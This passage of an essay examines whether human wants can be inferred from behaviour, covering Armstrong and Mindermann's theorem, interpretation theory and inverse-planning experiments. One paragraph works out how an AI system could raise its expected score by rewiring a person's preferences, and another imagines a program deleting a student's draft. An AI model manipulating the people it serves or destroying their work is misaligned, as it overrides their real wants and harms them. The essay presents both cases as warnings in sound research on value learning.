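| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and does it anyway |
| Sensible | Works unless the phone is in reach | +1 for sleeping, −1 for scrolling | She wants to sleep but gives in to the phone |
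| Sensible, signs reversed | The sensible planner, applied to the negative of the rewards | −1 for sleeping, +1 for scrolling | She wants to scroll but fails when the phone is in the kitchen |

The degenerate explanations can't be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. That shortest explanation is a planner and a reward function that together fit Ruth's policy. A program can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and a few more lines will turn the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations. For the greedy explanation, those lines amount to "give 1 if this is what the policy does here, and 0 otherwise" for the reward function and "pick the action with the highest reward" for the planner. If these extra steps never add more than *c* to the length, each degenerate explanation is at most *c* longer than the shortest.

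The last row of the table shows a separate problem. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. If (*p*, *R*) fits the policy, then so does (−*p*, −*R*), since the two minus signs cancel. With only two situations to explain, the reversed reading of Ruth is plausible, since she may love scrolling but be too lazy to get out of bed for the phone. This reading takes only two extra minus signs to write down, but applied to her whole life, it implies that she wants to be hungry, lonely and unemployed, and fails every day by having breakfast, seeing her friends and going to work.

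A small difference in length would still make the observer favour the shorter explanation somewhat. In the usual scheme, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's weight, so if the reversed explanation were four bits longer, the sensible one would be 16 times as likely. But the reversed explanation could also be the shorter one. Since both predict the same behaviour in every situation, no observation could change the ratio. By contrast, someone guessing the rule behind a list of numbers can usually discover that a guess is wrong by seeing more numbers.

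### What they proved and what they conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any programming language that meets a condition discussed below, the degenerate explanations are among the shortest and the reversed explanation is about as short as the sensible one. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but describe their arguments for this as "mostly qualitative". A sensible explanation here means one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They think anyone who could define this formally would probably have solved the whole problem already.

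One of their arguments is that human error is intricate. A sensible explanation has to specify how much a person errs in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Under the degenerate explanations, people either never err or always err to the same degree. This shows that the sensible explanation is long, but any explanation that reproduces a person's policy has to be long, because the policy itself is very complicated. The argument would need to show that the sensible explanation is longer than necessary.

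They therefore also argue that it contains information the policy lacks. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. In experiments on it, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So even someone who knew Ruth's policy perfectly would have to make many further choices to arrive at one account of her errors.

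The sensible explanation lets us compute both what Ruth does and a complete list of her mistakes, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces both. It must therefore be longer than the degenerate explanations, unless a little extra code is enough to get the list from the behaviour. That might be possible. If Ruth's brain really does work with something like wants and biases, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain them as parts. The degenerate explanations would then contain the sensible one, and listing her mistakes would take little more code.

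Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method of separating wants from errors. This seems weak. No general procedure can find the shortest program for something, and nobody has come close to writing down a complete human policy, so researchers would have failed whether or not the conjecture is true. The conjecture is plausible but open. If it is false, simplicity might favour the sensible explanation over the degenerate ones, but it still couldn't reliably tell that explanation from its mirror image.

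### Choosing a different measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language. Translating between two given languages adds at most a fixed length, but that length has no upper limit across all pairs of languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Ruth and every other explanation takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in such a language, so they restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign need only short programs. How short is a matter of intuition, and they note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

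This is a gap in the formal result, but it gives an observer little help. To design the language with the convenient "0", someone would already have to know what Ruth wants. Ordinary programming languages pass the test easily, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. A language with a lot of human psychology built in might favour the sensible explanation, but the reason would be the psychology, not the preference for short programs.

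Measures other than length have similar problems. Penalising running time as well would count against the greedy explanation, which consults the whole policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent explanation, which runs the policy only once. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate explanations, but one could still treat Ruth as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest, and the complexity can be divided in any proportion this way. Introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to the many ways machine-learning systems favour simple models, though he takes it as a sign that those would fail too.

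One reader of the reposted essay argued that a single ordinary observation was enough to dismiss the absurd explanations. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, whereas the reversed explanations imply that he wanted to stab himself and the indifferent one implies that he didn't care. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints would remove these and many other reward functions, but said that a vast number of unsafe or unreasonable ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that excluding them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand.

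The reader wasn't convinced, and the theorems don't show how many constraints it would take. But the sandwich counts against the reversed explanation only if we also assume that people generally try not to stab themselves and usually succeed, which is an excellent assumption but a normative one.

### A machine with three buttons

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple machine, H, whose entire program is known. H can press button 0 or button 1, and an outsider can press a third button, X. H starts out pressing button 0 every turn. Each time someone presses X, H switches to its other button, and it shuts down after a fixed number of turns.

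Armstrong gives three interpretations of H's goal. Suppose H runs for ten turns, and someone presses X once, after the fourth turn. H will press button 0 four times and button 1 six times.

| What H wants | Its score out of 10 | What X does to it | How to help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press button 0 | 4 | Overrides its wants, like coercive brain surgery | Leave X alone |
| To press button 1 | 6 | Frees it, as from annoying social obligations | Press X before it starts |
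| To press 0 until someone presses X, then 1, and so on | 10 | Changes which button it enjoys | Nothing helps or harms it |

Anyone trying to help H needs to know which reading is right, because the readings require different actions. But there is nothing more to find out, since H has no memories, moods or hidden motives that could support one reading over another.

Several readers objected that H has no wants. One thought a thermostat is more like a person than H is, because a thermostat senses the temperature and acts to correct it. Another asked what preferences his pen has, which leaves marks on paper until he presses a button to retract the tip. He suggested that a reward function truly describes an agent only if the agent works by predicting the consequences of its actions and picking those that score best, as a chess computer does. Anything else can be described as if it had a reward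 function, just as anyone can describe the solar system with the Earth at its centre by adding enough extra circles.

Armstrong replied that H was an example, not a proof, and asked what it would take for the idea of a reward function to apply. He thought many human values, particularly those we haven't examined much, behave like H and its buttons, swayed by influences we can't confidently class as relevant or irrelevant. He didn't think the chess computer settled the matter either, because a program that goes out of its way to keep its bishops may be designed to keep them, or it may be designed to win but use a badly written formula that overrates them.

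The readers seem right about H. It is more natural to conclude that H wants nothing than that it has wants nobody can discover, so it is a poor model of a person who plans, hopes and regrets. Armstrong's chess example is better, because the program does predict and evaluate, and we still have to decide whether its tendency to favour bishops is a goal or a fault. We could ask the programmer what the program was meant to do, but people have no programmer. Another reader proposed using evolution as the standard, so that X would count as damage if it lowered H's biological fitness. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. People use contraception, for example.

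A person's complete policy includes what they would do after watching manipulative advertising, or after far more drastic interference. If Ruth buys something after watching a manipulative advertisement, it may have made her buy what she didn't want, or it may have changed her wants, which she then acted on perfectly well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system could gain from this ambiguity even if it strongly favoured the first explanation. Suppose it is 99% sure that rewiring Ruth's behaviour would leave her wants unchanged, and it can achieve a score of 10 for her by leaving her alone. If it instead rewired her to pursue something very easy, it would score 30 if her wants changed and 9.95 if they didn't. The expected score from rewiring her is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 9.95, or about 10.15, which is higher than the 10 from leaving her alone.

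### More than ordinary underdetermination

The theorems go beyond the familiar difficulty that all evidence fits many theories. That difficulty also arises in physics, where one could replace simple laws acting on some initial state with an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This matters little to physicists when they only want predictions, as they mostly do, because both theories make the same ones. Ruth's assistant already has all the predictions. It needs to separate what she wants from the errors she makes, because it should lock the feed if she wants to sleep and leave it open if she wants to scroll. Physicists also need to separate laws from initial states when they ask what would have happened if things had started differently. But physics has no counterpart to an assistant that predicts everything correctly and still does the opposite of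 what it should.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* discusses a subtler objection from a reader called Veedrac. Simplicity might distinguish a real person pursuing good outcomes from a real person bungling the pursuit of bad ones, even if it can't distinguish two mathematical functions that differ by a pair of minus signs. Veedrac compared wants to temperature. We can number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is much simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, Veedrac said, there is an objective sense in which a person likes one thing more than another, because she really is in that emotional state.

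Armstrong argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that others adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the agent. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong uses his version to work out what would satisfy the agent instead. People adopt it towards each other instinctively and in much the same way, which makes preferences seem like objective facts. A superintelligent AI system could watch every video feed on Earth, predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong".

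Here Armstrong has moved from underdetermination to indeterminacy, and the theorems don't support that step. They concern policies, while Veedrac is talking about feelings, which a policy leaves out. A reader of the button essay pointed out that a claim can be true or false even if we can't prove it. Armstrong replied that in practice, having no values and having values that nobody can ever know are "not meaningfully different". That would be true only if behaviour were the sole possible evidence of someone's values.

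An agent's internal reasoning might show what it wants when its choices don't. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, though he has been betting as if he does. She calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. We might be able to tell which if we saw her thought process written out as a program. In one program, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls because they are good. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls because they are bad. Both programs lead to the same action, but the difference in their calculations seems to reveal what she wants.

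It does so only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain don't come with names. *Learning human preferences* separates three levels of knowledge: what an agent does, what algorithm produces its behaviour, and which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and its way of choosing actions. Simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from behaviour, but not for labelling the algorithm's parts. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" in a diagram of the agent changes nothing about how it works. Stretching the label for choosing actions to cover nearly the whole agent brings back the indifferent explanation, and stretching "preferences" in the same way brings back the greedy one. A commenter added that preferences may be something onlookers calculate from several parts of the algorithm, rather than one of its parts.

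The labels become less arbitrary once we say more about what preferences are like. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, for example, so a part of the brain that changes with every new piece of information is unlikely to contain them. Each such requirement rules out many ways of labelling the same brain. It is unclear how many requirements we would need, and Armstrong accepts that wants, beliefs and biases may be too entangled for even a long list to separate them.

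## How do people read one another's wants?

A man reaches his front door in the rain, pats both pockets and walks back to his car. Two neighbours who see this will agree that he wants to get indoors and has forgotten his keys. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that his behaviour also fits a reward function on which he wants to get wet, but neither neighbour will consider it. People make such judgements about each other all day and mostly agree. They can even judge wants that nobody has ever shown in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher de Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron's, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight.

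People must therefore be relying on assumptions that the theorem leaves out, about what others want and the mistakes they make. Philosophers have tried to write these assumptions down and psychologists have built models of them, but whether the assumptions are true is a separate question.

### Translating a stranger's words

Willard Quine raised a version of the problem for language in *Word and Object* (1960). A translator meets a man whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by repeating the word on other occasions to see whether he agrees. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, his answers fit "undetached rabbit part" just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. She could point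 to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. This won't help if the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as".

Quine concluded that no fact makes either translation correct. Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence only underdetermines the translation. The evidence in physics also fits many theories, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation differs from physics because the rival translations remain even after we have chosen a theory of nature and so settled all the physical facts. His answer depends on his view that meaning depends only on how people are disposed to speak in circumstances others can observe. Anyone who thinks the speaker's brain or experience matters too can side with Chomsky.

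The translator will still write "rabbit" in her dictionary. In Quine's view, she does this by empathy, assuming the man sees the world much as she does. If her translation has him saying silly things, she first suspects that the translation is wrong. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

Quine treated charity as a practical guide to choosing a translation. His student Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, made it a condition of having a mind, arguing that beliefs and desires exist only where they form a roughly rational pattern. Charity can leave more than one interpretation open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and be right about their colour, or mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought that no fact settles which interpretation is correct, and that this is as harmless as having both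 a Celsius and a Fahrenheit scale.

Ruth's observer faces a similar trade-off, since he can explain a late night by a different want or by a mistake. But these two explanations lead to different conclusions about whether to lock her phone, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers always show the same room as warmer.

### Working out beliefs, wants and meanings together

Davidson also showed how much an interpreter could learn from preferences alone. Suppose she can tell which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, but doesn't know what either means. She first looks for a word or phrase that joins sentences and affects his preferences the way "not both" would. From this she can work out which sentences negate others and which are true whatever happens.

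Next she works out his beliefs. Let *V*(*S*) be how welcome the news would be that a sentence *S* is true, on a scale where news of something already certain counts as 0, and let *p* be how likely he thinks *S* is. In the version of decision theory that Davidson borrowed from Richard Jeffrey,

*p* × *V*(*S*) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(not *S*) = 0.

Suppose the speaker rates the news "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and the news "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow" at 1 each. If he rates news of a war at −99 and of finding no quarter at −0.01, he must be 99% sure that there will be no war and only about 1% sure of finding a quarter. Finally, the interpreter connects the speaker's sentences with the world. If the speaker becomes surer of a sentence whenever it rains nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

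This is an elegant answer to Hausman's worry that choices reveal wants only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. But the interpreter can recognise a preference when she sees one, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot do. Davidson acknowledged that his data already involved mental attitudes. An observer who has only behaviour could mistake every preference for its opposite, and the method gives her no reason not to.

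The method also depends on the speaker's preferences being consistent. Davidson accepted that the less rational a person is, the less clearly anyone can say what that person believes and wants. The method therefore works worst for the people whose mistakes an assistant most needs to recognise.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including every particle in his body, his whole history and what he would have done in other circumstances. The interpreter doesn't yet know what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis was asking how far the physical facts settle these things, not how anyone could find them out in practice.

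He proposed six constraints on the answer. He drew them from common sense because everyone shares concepts such as desire, and he thought a definition based on specialist science would define something else. Three are about Karl's language: he generally tries to speak truthfully, his language has rules that someone could state in a finite and fairly simple way, and his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. A fourth requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether described in his language or ours.

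The other two principles largely determine which wants we assign to Karl. Under the Rationalization Principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that each action is the best available given those beliefs and desires. Under the Principle of Charity, he should believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would in his place. Lewis made the part about desires more exact by requiring some set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires if combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires if combined with his. If Karl stirs salt into his coffee, for example, he may like sweet coffee as we do and think the salt is sugar. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects basic values, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

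The table applies these two principles to the readings of Ruth that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out. It also adds a reading in which she simply prefers scrolling.

| Reading of Ruth | Does it give her good reasons for what she does? | Are her wants ones we could share? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | No | No |
| She wants to do exactly what she does, whatever it is | Yes, always | No |
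| She hates everything she does | No | No |
| She wants to be hungry, lonely and unemployed, and keeps failing | No | No |
| She wants to sleep but gives in to the phone | Yes, except when the phone is in reach | Yes |
| She wants to sleep, but at eleven she wants to scroll more | Yes | Yes, more or less |

Each absurd reading fails at least one test, regardless of the program's length. This is surely close to how the neighbours dismiss the idea that the man at the door wants to get wet. The principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so they supply what the theorem shows to be missing and don't contradict it.

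But the last two readings both remain possible, and Ruth's assistant has to choose between them. If she wants to sleep, she often acts against her own reasons. If she would rather scroll, all her actions make sense, but her complaints the next morning are harder to explain. Lewis expected cases like this. He thought that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. He didn't say how much rationality an interpreter should give up for the sake of charity.

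Lewis refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". This is a reasonable bet, since people do seem to know more about wants than they can put into principles, but it isn't evidence, because no proof could count against it. It also doesn't help with Ruth, since neither of the remaining readings of her fits the constraints perfectly.

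### Does the best interpretation make it true?

Philosophers disagree about what follows if the two readings of Ruth remain tied after every observation of her behaviour. Interpretivists hold that what a person wants is whatever the best interpretation assigns to them. Davidson argued that the best interpretation is "as objectively correct as can be", even though interpreters rely on their own beliefs and standards to reach it, because we have no other idea of what desires are really like to compare it with. Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), accepted that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially without any deeper fact making one of them right. On this view, if the best readings of Ruth are tied, it is indeterminate which of them is right.

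Realists about mental states hold that a want is something in a person's head that helps cause her behaviour. Jerry Fodor, for example, argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that to desire something is to have a mental representation of it that plays a certain causal role. For a realist, a tie shows only that Ruth's behaviour is not enough to establish what she wants, and facts about her brain may still settle the question.

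The two views agree about many cases, such as the man at the door, who wants to get indoors on either view. Both can also allow that Ruth has no exact number of late nights she would keep, because a realist has no reason to expect her brain to contain one. They differ over why she scrolled last Tuesday. Lewis is hard to place, since he lets interpretation assign Karl's wants but gives the interpreter all the facts about Karl's brain. When two interpretations fit Karl's behaviour equally well, Lewis can use facts about the brain to choose between them, but only with principles that connect brain states to wants.

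Interpretivism would also change the problem of comparing Ruth's wish to read in bed with her partner's wish for darkness. Davidson argued that an interpreter can understand other people only by fitting their values to her own, so she already has a basis for comparing their wishes. This seems right as an account of what people do, but it makes the comparison depend on the interpreter. Someone who can't sleep with a light on may judge the partner's wish to be stronger than someone who reads until two in the morning would.

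### Looking inside the head

If realists are right, the obvious next step is to examine the brain. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes defining values by what happens there. Sotala argues that economists' preferences leave out too much because they only record what a person would choose. In one experiment, young children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats anyway, so someone who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that they preferred two.

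Sotala starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which situations tend to bring rewards. He suggests that human values are concepts for situations that have brought a person rewards before, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain may record much of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. If Ruth feels warmly about old friends and uneasy about tired mornings, then whatever she does at eleven, both feelings are evidence of her values.

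The brain has more than one process that could count as wanting. Sotala cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who separates "wanting", which is closer to craving, from "liking", which is closer to enjoyment. Drugs and other interventions can suppress either without affecting the other. Ruth may crave the feed without enjoying it much. Sotala bases his definition mainly on liking, because he thinks that behaviour we want without liking is closer to compulsion. He calls this an intuition and a preliminary conjecture. Most people would probably share it, but it could not have come from a brain scan. This illustrates Armstrong's point that knowing how an algorithm works doesn't tell us which part to label "preferences".

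Liking doesn't always give the right answer either. Sotala describes how bad feelings spread from one thing to another. Someone afraid of snakes may start turning down trips to the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might invite her to one. By his definition, her dread of invitations looks like one of her values. A therapist would treat it as an obstacle to the life she wants, and she would probably agree. Deciding between these descriptions requires judging which feelings reflect her values and which are side effects of learning.

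Brain evidence could still be very useful. If researchers could recognise craving, enjoyment and losing track of time in the brain, they could find out which of them keeps Ruth up. They could learn to label these states by studying other people as well as Ruth. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated his problem "in an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is the same kind of being as other people. We could call a state in Ruth's brain a wish for sleep because states of that type usually send people to bed, even if hers often fails to. We could then say that she wants to sleep and fails to act on it, which her own behaviour could not establish. We would still be assuming that most people who go to bed want to.

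### Experiments on reading goals

Psychologists have tried to find out which assumptions people use. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a simple figure moving through a space with three marked places it might be heading for. Some scenes also contained a wall. Participants rated how likely each goal was, and the researchers compared their ratings with a computer model's. For each goal, the model calculated how likely a noisily rational agent with that goal would be to take the observed steps, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the goal was. The model's ratings closely matched people's. This approach is called inverse planning because it works backwards from actions to the goal that the agent was planning to reach.

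An example from de Font-Reaulx shows how we can use the method to recognise a mistake. Ben, who hates anchovies, takes a can of them from a shelf that also holds tuna. Suppose we think there is a 98% chance that he wants tuna and a 2% chance that he wants anchovies, and that he takes the wrong can one time in 20. Then the probability that he made a mistake is 0.98 × 0.05 / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95), or about 72%. This depends on how careless we already think he is. If he takes the wrong can only one time in 100, the probability falls to about 33%.

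Noisy rationality treats a mistake as a slip in a single action. People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead, and others seem to allow for this. At 18 months, infants already help adults after seeing them try something and fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only part of the way. Such an agent considers a limited, randomly varying number of possibilities, then carries out a partial plan towards a promising point. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The program infers the agent's goal by keeping many guesses about what the agent wants and what it has planned so far, and dropping those that stop fitting what the agent does.

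They tested the program in mazes with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one run, the agent needs to collect two other keys before opening a door near the blue gem. It uses its first key on the door too early and can then never reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent's goal was the blue gem. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs, six of which involved detours or failures, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. A model based on noisy rationality reached only 0.51, even though it had seen the runs in advance.

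In one run, for example, the agent picks up a key that makes the yellow gem look likely, then turns back for another key that it needs for the blue gem. People and the program switched their guess to blue. The noisy model kept favouring yellow because it assumes any step can be a random slip, which makes backtracking unsurprising. With only eight people and ten specially chosen runs, the exact figures mean little, but the difference is large and has a clear explanation.

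The program could also infer real people's goals. When five people moved through the mazes themselves, its best guess after three quarters of a run was right 79% of the time, compared with 73% in a task where they built words out of lettered blocks. But it only had to choose among three gems or five words, all equally likely at the start, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's real goals have no such limit. The options also didn't include wasting keys or avoiding gems, so the program never had to rule out the reversed readings.

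De Font-Reaulx argues that people can predict what a stranger would think of a scorpion, without a list of three options to choose from, because most wants serve other wants. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. She probably doesn't enjoy being vaccinated, so she must value it for what it prevents. If having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it 0, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 15% to 5%, then being vaccinated is worth −5 − (−15) = 10. An observer who knows what she thinks of flu and of vaccines can predict that she will want one before she has shown any interest in it. Similarly, we can work out what a stranger would think of a scorpion because we know that people value their health.

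This lets an observer infer much more, but the observer still needs another way to identify the basic wants. Miriam's wants would fit together just as well if each were replaced by its opposite. We reject that version because nobody we know wants to be ill, and in doing so we apply the principle of charity again.

### Correct, or merely shared?

The researchers knew which gem the agent was after, so their experiments can show whether people are right about goals as well as whether they agree. Nobody assigned Ruth a goal for Tuesday night, so her friends' judgments can't be checked in the same way. If they all say that she wants to sleep and can't put the phone down, they may agree only because they make the same assumptions. If they learned those assumptions from each other, or inherited them, agreement among ten friends is hardly better evidence than one friend's opinion.

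The assumptions seem to work, since people who rely on them make friends, run businesses and bring up children. But the reversed reading of Ruth predicts the same behaviour, so successful prediction can't favour either reading. Successful help looks like better evidence. If a friend takes Ruth's phone away at eleven and Ruth thanks her in the morning, the friend seems to have been right. Ruth's thanks support the friend's reading, provided that people generally thank others for giving them what they wanted. Hardly anyone would doubt this, but it is another of the shared assumptions, so we are partly using the assumptions to support each other.

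An interpretivist such as Lewis has less to worry about. If the common-sense theory of persons defines what a desire is, it can't be wrong about desires in general, though it may be wrong about a particular person such as Karl. This works only as far as people share the same theory. Joan Miller's *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984) tested whether they do. She asked Hindu adults and children in Mysore, India, and adults and children in Chicago to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. The American adults referred more often to general character traits, and the Hindu adults to people's roles and circumstances. The youngest children in the two groups differed little, which suggests that people learn these ways of explaining behaviour as they grow up.

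One Hindu participant described a lawyer whose motorcycle burst a tyre, throwing his passenger onto the road. The lawyer took the injured man to a hospital and went on to court without waiting to hear how serious the injury was, and the passenger died. Americans who heard such stories still tended to explain them by character, so the difference in the events the two groups described doesn't fully account for the difference in their explanations. The lawyer could have been irresponsible and cared too much about his career, or he could have been acting on a duty to his client and may not have realised how badly the passenger was hurt. These explanations attribute different wants to him, and the second also attributes a false belief.

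Both of Miller's groups used both kinds of explanation, though in different proportions, so the results don't show that the whole theory varies. Nothing suggests that the groups would disagree about the man at the door or the scorpion, and they may well share Lewis's platitudes in cases like these. The lawyer's case is more like Ruth's, because he had several respectable motives and an observer has to decide which one he acted on. If people from different places learn to decide this differently, a system trained on explanations from Chicago might attribute different wants to the lawyer than one trained on explanations from Mysore.

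## Can a model of human error be assumed or learned?

A friend can call one of Ruth's late nights a mistake without a theory of mistakes, but a program that infers what she wants needs a rationality model, an assumption about how a person's wants lead to choices, including mistaken ones. Researchers can write this model by hand, using what psychologists know about human error, or try to have the program learn it from data.

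The usual choice is noisy rationality. In a situation *s*, the probability that a person takes action *a* is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*)),

where, as before, *Q* is the total reward she can expect and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. The sum runs over all the actions *b* open to her. Her errors fall on both sides of every choice, so with enough observations they average out. Many human errors aren't like that.

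### When errors all point the same way

Suppose an evening's scrolling is worth 5 to Ruth, and being rested the next day is worth 8. Suppose also that she discounts hyperbolically, as people often do, which means that the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A simple version of the formula is

value = *r* / (1 + delay),

with the delay in days. At eleven on Tuesday, scrolling is worth 5 to her and a rested Wednesday is worth 8/2 = 4, so she scrolls. If someone had asked her the previous Thursday, five days earlier, scrolling on Tuesday would have been worth 5/6, or about 0.83, and a rested Wednesday 8/7, or about 1.14, so she would have chosen sleep. Somebody who discounted at a constant rate, halving a reward for every day of delay, would never switch in this way, because adding five days to both delays would leave the ratio between the two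 values unchanged.

If Ruth is also a little noisy, with β = 1, she scrolls on about 73% of nights when scrolling counts for 5 and being rested counts for 4. An observer who assumes that she is noisy but has no other bias will conclude that scrolling is worth 1 more to her than being rested, and will become more confident of this the longer they watch. In fact scrolling is worth 3 less, and with noise alone she would scroll on only about 5% of nights. Adjusting β doesn't correct the error, because a noisily rational person picks the better option more than half the time at any positive β.

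An observer who knows about hyperbolic discounting can explain both the Tuesday choice and the Thursday one, but the formula fits several readings of what she wants equally well. Thursday's choice may show what she wants, because nothing was tempting her then. Tuesday's may show it instead, because plans made days ahead can be unrealistic, and by Tuesday she knows how her day went and how much she needs an hour to herself. Or her wants may have changed in between, and she chose correctly both times.

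To get an answer, an observer has to assume that delay in itself makes no difference to what Ruth wants. The 5 and the 8 then belong to her reward function, and the discounting belongs to her planner. This assumption is sensible for most of Ruth's evenings, and it can be useful. If talking to her friend abroad on a Friday is worth 9 to her, she will choose it over sleep both on the night and five days ahead (1.5 against 1.14), so the observer can distinguish her Fridays from her Tuesdays. But the assumption is normative, and her choices on the two dates can't confirm it.

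### Writing the biases in

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into a program that infers preferences. Their agents walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her more from close by. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program compares many possible agents, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are and whether they foresee temptation. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each agent is, given the route taken.

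In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two of three occasions and took the detour to the café on the other. A model with noise but no discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes little sense for someone who prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues had no true answer to check this against, so they asked people. Of 50 participants who saw the same three walks, 54% thought that she preferred the café, with a margin of error that includes an even split. In another experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate information and had gone to the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's. Participants who weren't told what the agent knew favoured different explanations, for example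 that she was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. People evidently allow for bias, but how much depends on what they think the person knew. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human opinion.

Writing biases in by hand also requires picking the right ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She has underestimated the work, and she misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer instead that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

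### Having the program learn them

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and output the moves that a particular demonstrator would make. They could then search for the rewards that would make the network output the moves they had observed. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this with no assumptions, so they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps. They also needed a second assumption, and tried two alternatives. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 maps. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was reasonably competent, so they started the network as a near-perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the data.

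The twelve simulated demonstrators were one optimal planner, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and noisy versions of all six. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned with it and measured how much of the best possible true reward they obtained. Averaged over the demonstrators, the version with known rewards obtained 89.5%, and the version without them about 86%. Learning the bias therefore worked better on average than using the same kind of network and assuming noisy rationality (80%) or perfect rationality (67%).

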